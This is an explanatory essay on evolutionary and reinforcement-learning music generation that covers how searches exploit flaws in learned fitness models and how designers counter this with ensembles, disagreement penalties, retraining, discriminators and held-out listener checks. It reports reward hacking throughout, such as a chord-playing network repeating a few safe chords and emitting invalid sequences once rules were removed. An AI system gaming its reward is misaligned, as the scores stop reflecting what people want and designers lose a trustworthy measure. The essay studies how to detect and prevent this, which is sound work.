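The grid would stop plain tones from filling every cell, but it may not stop the search from making sounds quieter. The 96 features leave out overall loudness, so a quieter copy of a sound lands in the same cell. The copy is less likely to clip, and it usually compresses better if the program stores audio as whole numbers. Unless the program equalises loudness first, quieter copies could replace the originals in many cells.

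The reported mean of 0.464 is also surprisingly low. By the formula, a sound without faults scores at least 6/7, or about 0.86, even if it doesn't compress at all. To average 0.464, the sounds would need the equivalent of about three of the six faults at every moment. Either they were very faulty or the calculation included another step. The scores based on reference notes use an exponent that can reduce any value already below 1, and a similar exponent here could explain the low mean.

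## Improving and checking the fitness model

Restricting the search leaves the fitness model's errors in place. A designer can also change the model by combining several models, lowering the scores of candidates they disagree on, or retraining them on bad candidates that the search finds. These methods make some errors harder to exploit, but listeners still have to judge whether the results sound better.

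### Combining models

A second model helps only if it makes different errors from the first. The table gives invented scores for a search for flute sounds. Models A and B learned from the same recordings, in which the flute's keys often click, and both overrate clicks. Model C learned from other recordings and overrates a high whistle.

| Candidate | Listeners | A | B | C | Average of A and B | Average of A and C |
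|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean flute note | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Note with a click | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Note with a whistle | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Note with both | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Averaging A with B barely helps, because the note with a click still scores highest. Averaging A with C gives the clean note 0.81, a note with only a click or only a whistle 0.65, and a note with both faults 0.95. The worst sound still scores highest, but adding C makes it harder to reach. A search that changes one thing at a time would stay with the clean note, though crossing a clicking parent with a whistling one could still produce both faults at once.

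The calculation for keeping the best of n candidates can be extended to several models. If each of m models has errors with variance 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation r, the variance of their average error is

r + (1 − r)/m

With 10,000 candidates and one model, the winner's expected quality is 2.7. Adding a second model with independent errors raises it to 3.1. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 2.8, and even with a thousand models correlated this strongly, it reaches only 2.9.

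An easy way to get more models is to train the same network again from different random starting weights, but the copies learn from the same examples. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* describes GAPT, a system that scores how well chords fit a melody by averaging eight models (four designs, each trained from two random starts). When the researchers trained a chord-playing network on these scores without GAPT's main safeguard, it still learned to repeat a few simple chords that fitted the melody. None of the eight models scored variety across pieces.

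Models that measure different things are less likely to share a flaw, but the designer has to weight them, as in AutoSynth's eight-part reward. Written rules, like those in Spector and Alpern's hybrid critic, can also cover candidates unlike anything in the training data.

Averaging the models' scores lets one very high score make up for a low one. Taking the lowest score prevents this, but then one model's low score is enough to reject a sound, so a model that wrongly gives low scores to all distorted sounds would block them all.

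### Penalties for uncertain scores

Disagreement between models is a sign that a score may be wrong. A search can use it as a penalty:

fitness = average score − k × disagreement

Here disagreement is the standard deviation of the models' scores, and k sets the size of the penalty. With two models, the standard deviation is half the difference between their scores, so setting k to 1 gives the lower of the two scores. In the table, the note with a click drops from 0.65 to 0.35 under A and C, while the clean note drops only from 0.81 to 0.80.

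The penalty can also remove a false optimum. In the earlier example, a cubic curve through four listeners' ratings gave a synthesizer note 17.5 out of 10 at full brightness. A second model that joins the same ratings with straight lines and extends the last one gives 3.5 there. At a brightness of 0.3, where listeners had rated a note, both models give 7. With k set to 1, the score at full brightness falls to 3.5, which is below the score at 0.3, so the search no longer moves toward full brightness.

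However, the penalty does not catch errors that the models share. A and B differ by only 0.04 on the note with a click, so the note keeps a score of 0.91. The penalty also lowers the scores of good new sounds, because models' scores tend to differ on anything unlike their training examples. A designer looking for new sounds may do better to play these candidates to a listener than to penalise them. None of the music systems described so far uses this kind of penalty, so the case for it in music rests on reasoning rather than experiments.

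### Retraining on what the search finds

Combining models and penalising disagreement between them only make errors harder to exploit, but retraining can correct them. The designer adds high-scoring bad candidates to the training data as negative examples, retrains the model, and runs the search again.

Machado, Romero and Manaris tested a version of this with images in *Experiments in Computational Aesthetics* (2007). They trained a neural network to distinguish 3,322 paintings by 14 well-known artists from 3,500 random images made by an evolutionary art program. The network received 41 measurements of each image, such as how well it compressed. Networks of this design misclassified about 0.6 per cent of the images held back from training.

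Evolution then searched for images that the network would classify as paintings, and found the first within four generations. The random images tended to be very simple or very complex, while paintings were often in between, so the network could separate the two groups largely by complexity. The search therefore only had to produce images of medium complexity.

Machado and colleagues added all 2,500 images from the run to the non-paintings, retrained the network and started again. They did this for 11 rounds, and in every round evolution found images that the network confidently classified as paintings. The eleventh round took longer, 16 generations instead of four, but the best scores still came close to the maximum. The style of the images changed from round to round, as the researchers wanted, but the result is less encouraging for a designer who wants convincing paintings.

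They explain the repeated failures with an example that has only two measurements. Suppose the paintings cluster around (4, 3) and the earlier evolved images around (6, 4). The rule "a painting has a first measurement of at most 5.5" separates the two groups. But it ignores the second measurement, so an image at (0, 10) counts as a painting although it is further from the paintings than the earlier images were. Retraining may change the rule to "between 2.5 and 5.5", which excludes that image but still accepts one at (4, 10). With 41 measurements, there are many more ways for the rule to accept images unlike the paintings.

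Machado and colleagues argue that the images must eventually approach the paintings if the search and the network can both keep up. Their 11 rounds don't establish this, because they judged the changes in style by eye and the images did not get steadily closer to paintings.

Retraining also had a drawback. The researchers took the networks that guided the first and eleventh rounds and tested them on three new sets of images. The table shows how many images each network classified as paintings.

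| Images | First round | Eleventh round |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 masterpieces by other artists | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| 947 paintings found through Google | 96.4% | 90.9% |
| 278 images evolved by people | 18.0% | 10.1% |

The later network rejected more of the evolved images, but it also rejected about two and a half times as many of the paintings found online. The 278 evolved images were students' favourites from interactive evolution, so rejecting more of them is not clearly an improvement. The training labels recorded where an image came from, not whether it was bad. Similarly, automatically labelling every evolved banjo sound as a negative example would teach the model to reject the convincing ones too. A listener could pick out the unconvincing sounds instead, but that takes time.

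In *Breaking the Mould* (2020), Correia, Machado and colleagues made the procedure more selective. They ran 30 searches per round and added images to the training set as negatives only if the network had accepted them as paintings and they differed from one another. Any that still passed as paintings after retraining stayed in the set. The researchers expected later searches to produce similar images through the same flaw, and these would be added until the network learned to reject them. One round of retraining may therefore not be enough to remove a flaw.

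When the network made the opposite mistake and classified a real painting as evolved, they removed the painting from the training set. This made the network's task easier but narrowed the range of paintings it learned to accept as real. In music, the same step could discard the most unusual recordings, which may be the ones a designer most wants the model to recognise as good.

The earlier experiment also suggests that an independent evaluator is more likely to detect what has gone wrong if its inputs differ from those of the fitness model. Machado and colleagues trained other networks on the same images with different sets of measurements, without using these networks to guide evolution. Between the first and twelfth rounds of training, the error on held-back images rose from 1.6 to 2.4 per cent for networks that used 18 of the 41 measurements. It fell from 0.48 to 0.41 per cent for networks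 that used 246, most of them taken from separate parts of the image. Evolution seems to have exploited the measurements that guided it and left the others largely unaffected.

There is less evidence from music. Many of the same researchers used a neural network to evolve variations on a Bach invention in *A Corpus-Based Hybrid Approach to Music Analysis and Composition*. They also found significant correlations between a critic's judgements and the emotional responses of 23 people, but this tested the critic's accuracy, not the effect of retraining it on evolved music.

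*The Popular Critic* (Loughran and O'Neill, 2016) uses a collection of melodies to evolve a critic, then uses the critic to shape a new melody, which becomes input in turn. A melody's fitness depends on how well it conforms to the popular opinion of the other melodies. Unlike retraining on negative examples, this loop may let a melody that one critic overrates help shape the next critic's standard.

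### Composers and critics that evolve together

The paintings gave the image networks a fixed human standard. In the 1990s, Peter Todd and Gregory Werner tried a more radical approach, letting the critics evolve along with the composers. They modeled this on birdsong, in which males sing and females choose mates partly by song. According to the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Werner's 1997 paper *Too many love songs* addressed why animal signals are so varied, which earlier models had done little to explain.

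In this kind of system, the composers' genes encode songs and the critics' genes encode preferences. For example, a critic can carry a table of how likely each note is to follow any other. Critics choose mates among the composers by their songs, and their offspring inherit songs and preferences with some variation. Neither side has a fixed target, because a change in the critics' preferences changes which songs succeed.

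Some of Todd and Werner's critics also favoured surprise. Suppose a critic's table gives G a 70 per cent chance of following C and F sharp a 1 per cent chance. If surprise is the probability of the most likely next note minus that of the note played, moving from C to F sharp scores 0.69 and moving from C to G scores 0. The composers evolved a wide and constantly changing variety of songs when critics favoured surprise.

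This keeps the search from settling on one trick, but it doesn't account for human listeners. Composers and critics can converge on a kind of music that people find meaningless, and greater variety would not reveal the problem. Machado and colleagues quote Todd and Werner's warning that, without human influence on the critics, the system "can rapidly evolve its own unconstrained aesthetics". This drift counts as gaming if the purpose is to please an audience, because the scores no longer measure what the audience likes, but it is a finding if the purpose is to study how musical conventions arise.

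People can also take part in the system. In *On the Development of Critics in Evolutionary Computation Artists*, Romero, Machado and colleagues describe a "Hybrid Society" in which human and artificial composers and critics judge one another's work. In its first experiments, the artificial members created and judged drum patterns for ten instruments over 16 time steps. The human participants can change, so no listener has to stay for the whole experiment. But the system still needs several people, and their influence depends on how often they take part.

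### A discriminator for live accompaniment

GAPT also trains an evaluator alongside the music-maker, but ties it to human music. Its task is to play chords under a melody that a musician is improvising, without knowing which note comes next. The chord-playing network first learned from pop and folk songs. It then improved through reinforcement learning, with a reward that adds three parts of equal weight:

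- the average score from the eight models of how well the chords fit the melody;
- penalties for invalid output, too much silence, stopping early, and playing one chord more than four times in a row;
- a realism reward from a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish human chord sequences from those that the chord player currently produces.

If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a sequence is human, the realism reward is

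−log(1 − D)

A sequence that the discriminator scores at D = 0.5 gets a reward of 0.69, and one at D = 0.9 gets 2.30. If the chord player starts repeating a few safe chords, those chords become new negative examples, the discriminator learns to recognise them, and their reward falls. Realistic chords that ignore the melody get lower scores from the eight other models.

If the discriminator learns too quickly, it can give every machine-made sequence a near-zero probability of being real, which leaves the chord player with no useful signal about what to improve. The researchers therefore updated the discriminator only once every five steps for the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. After that, they updated it only when the average realism reward over the last three steps was above 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.63. In all, they updated it 67 times.

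The table shows the results on held-back melodies. Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the chord sequences. ReaLchords is an earlier system that uses the fit models and rules but no discriminator. Wikifonia is a collection of melodies that none of the chord players had trained on.

| Chords | Harmony, main test | Diversity, main test | Harmony, Wikifonia | Diversity, Wikifonia |
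|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Human | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

Without the discriminator, reinforcement learning improved harmony but reduced diversity, even with a penalty for departing too far from a reference model. With the discriminator, diversity returned almost to the human level on the main test, and harmony did not decline. When the researchers repeated the training from three random starts, the gain in diversity was much larger than the variation between runs. The gain in harmony was small by comparison.

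The diversity measure relies on vectors from one of the eight fit models, so it is not fully independent of the training. The harmony measure is a simple count and does not depend on a learned model. Neither measures whether the music is good. Human chords score far better on harmony.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. They played a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised while watching the upcoming chords. GAPT had the highest average ratings for matching the melody, adapting quickly, and giving the player control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords". The repetition rule cannot prevent this, because alternating between two chords never repeats either chord more than four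 times in a row.

The study is good evidence that musicians preferred GAPT in important respects. It is weaker evidence that the discriminator was the reason, because ReaLchords was also trained on fewer songs and without a term that encourages variety. The musicians did not play with the version of GAPT that lacked only the discriminator.

In another test, the researchers removed all the rules but kept the eight fit models and the discriminator. The chord player exploited the remaining rewards with invalid sequences, such as ones that broke the required pattern of starting a chord and then continuing it. The output was so degenerate that they could not report meaningful harmony or diversity scores. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output stopped the exploit and brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1 on the main test.

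Strengthening either safeguard did not help. Doubling the weight of the rules lowered harmony to 0.475, and doubling the weight of the discriminator lowered it to 0.456. Diversity fell slightly in both cases. Giving the discriminator the melody as well as the chords also made the results worse, with harmony at 0.467 and diversity at 23.5. The researchers suspect that it memorised particular songs instead of learning what human chords are like in general.

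A similar discriminator could work in an evolutionary search, with the current population supplying the negative examples. But it would reward sounds that resemble the human-made examples it was trained on, so it would suit accompaniment for pop songs better than a search for sounds nobody has heard before.

### Rewarding whole sets of music

GAPT's fit models score each piece separately, so they can't detect a lack of variety across pieces. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to train a music generator on scores for whole sets of pieces.

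The generator makes two batches of music from the same text prompts. The program scores both batches and labels the higher-scoring one positive and the other negative. It then goes through the prompts one by one, swaps the two pieces made from each prompt between the batches, and keeps the swap only if the positive batch's score rises. Training moves the generator towards the positive batch and away from the negative one. The score can therefore rate the batch as a whole, and the swaps still show which pieces contribute to it.

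Bai and colleagues used this method with 20 scores. One score came from a rating model that takes its input from a CLAP audio encoder. The model was trained on 2,301 ratings, from 1 to 5, that 63 people gave to 1,676 machine-made pieces. That is fewer than 1.4 ratings per piece, so one person's taste could decide many of the labels.

After the generator was trained with this rating model, its new pieces had higher predicted ratings than the original generator's pieces in 85.2 per cent of comparisons. In a blind test, 21 listeners preferred the new pieces in 60.2 per cent of comparisons, a real improvement but much smaller than the model predicted.

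Factors other than gaming may explain part of the gap. The two tests used different mixes of prompts, and the listeners heard five-second excerpts from 32-second pieces. People also choose inconsistently when two clips are close in quality, which pulls their preferences towards 50 per cent.

A second generator learned to match the statistics of a collection of human music, without using any ratings. It won 78.3 per cent of the comparisons according to the rating model and 61.0 per cent according to listeners. Bai and colleagues suggest that the first generator did slightly worse with listeners because it had overfitted to the rating model. That is plausible, but the difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance, because each percentage comes from only 420 comparisons. It is safer to conclude that the first generator's higher predicted ratings did not lead to detectably better results with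 listeners.

The set-level scores show how much results can depend on the choice of evaluator. Many of them use the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which turns pieces into vectors and compares the average and spread of the vectors in two sets. The table covers three generators trained to reduce this distance and shows how often each beat the original generator on each measure. Both distances are to the same collection of instrumental music.

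| Trained to match | Own score | Rating model | Distance by compression network | Distance by CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collection, by compression network | 70.5% | 51.4% | 70.5% | 1.0% |
| The collection, by CLAP | 73.6% | 58.3% | 61.5% | 73.5% |
| Descriptions written by a language model, by CLAP | 99.8% | 64.6% | 8.3% | 1.3% |

The first generator moved closer to the collection according to the compression network, but almost always further away according to CLAP. Both distances used the same formula and collection, and only the network that produced the vectors differed. Each percentage is the share of wins, regardless of their size, so 1.0 per cent may reflect a small but consistent loss. Still, a designer who looked only at the compression network's distance would have seen only improvement.

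The higher predicted ratings of the two generators trained with CLAP are also weaker evidence than they look. The rating model uses a CLAP encoder too, so it may share some of the errors that the training exploited.

Training on FAD scores for single pieces reduced diversity by 17.7 per cent on average, while training on FAD scores for whole sets reduced it by only 3.2 per cent. Bai and colleagues also trained a generator directly on diversity, which raised diversity by 40.8 per cent but made the music worse, since an incoherent collection can be very diverse. When they switched at random between the diversity score and the rating model during training, both scores improved.

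An evolutionary algorithm could score candidates in a similar way, by how much each one adds to the population. A second good bass sound would then score lower if it closely resembled the first. However, this scoring wouldn't correct the model that judges whether the sounds are good.

### Which candidates listeners should hear

Listeners can't hear every candidate, so they should start with the highest-scoring ones, because selection concentrates the model's errors there. The next most useful are those on which several models disagree. A listener's rating shows whether such a sound is a good new one or a model's error, and the designer can add the rating to the training data. Listeners should also hear a few winners from earlier generations for comparison, because otherwise a low rating could just mean that the synthesizer never makes good flute sounds.

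The listening test should hide each sound's score and generation, play the sounds in random order, and equalise their loudness, as Bai and colleagues did. Otherwise, listeners may favour the latest sounds because they expect progress, or the loudest because they stand out.

For example, a search could run for 200 generations and pause every 25 to play ten sounds: five with the highest scores, three whose scores differ widely between models, and two earlier winners. That makes 80 sounds. If each lasts four seconds and takes another three to rate, the checks take each listener a little over nine minutes. With 100 candidates per generation, rating every sound in the search would take almost 39 hours.

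The best interval between checks depends on how fast the sounds are changing. A designer should check more often when the score jumps or when the candidates no longer resemble anything listeners have rated. A late check does less harm if the search saves every generation, as the Oslo system does.

A few ratings can reveal an obvious fault but not a slight decline. Suppose listeners compare the best sound from generation 50 with the best from generation 200, and the two are equally good. In 20 independent comparisons, a split of 12 to 8 or wider would occur by chance about half the time. In 100 comparisons, a split of 60 to 40 or wider would do so only about 6 per cent of the time.

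Listeners can also intervene in the search. In an earlier art program that Machado and colleagues describe, the user could score the current images at any stage, and those scores overruled the program's own. *Modelling human preference in evolutionary art* presents this as a compromise that needs much less human effort than full interactive evolution but still lets a person guide the search. However, overruling the score of one clicking flute does not change the model, so it will overrate the next one too. For the correction to last, the listener's rating must also become a training example.

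### Keeping one evaluator out of the search

A held-out evaluator must not contribute to the fitness score. It should also differ from the fitness model in its training data and inputs, because a similar model may have the same flaws. AutoSynth's production-quality rating may share its fitness model's flaws for this reason.

A held-out model can stop being an independent check if a designer uses it to choose between results, even if it is not part of the fitness formula. For example, if a designer saves eight versions of a sound and keeps the one the model scores highest, that score is likely to be somewhat too high, although the selection pressure is much weaker than in thousands of rounds of evolution. The same happens when a designer tries many search settings and reports only the one with the highest held-out score.

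A language model can also serve as a held-out judge, but its highest scores need checking. In the earlier experiment with evolved texts, differences among the highest scores did not predict readers' ratings.

Romero and colleagues propose four increasingly difficult tests for an artificial critic. It should identify who made a work, then identify its style, then match human ratings of a fixed set of works, and finally take part in a changing society of human and artificial critics that judge its opinions. The first two tests are easy to run because they have clear right answers. But Sturm's network recognised dance styles by tempo alone, so a model can pass a style test and still be easy to game. The third test does not cover candidates that a search produces later. Only the fourth exposes the critic to new work and changing opinions, and it needs people throughout.

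Ratings used to retrain the model cannot also provide an independent final check. If the model is retrained on ratings from listeners who marked the clicking flutes as bad, its later agreement with those listeners partly reflects that training. A designer can avoid this by dividing the listeners into two groups. One rates sounds during the search, and those ratings may change the model, the settings or the stopping point. The other hears only the finished sounds, mixed with earlier winners and human-made examples.
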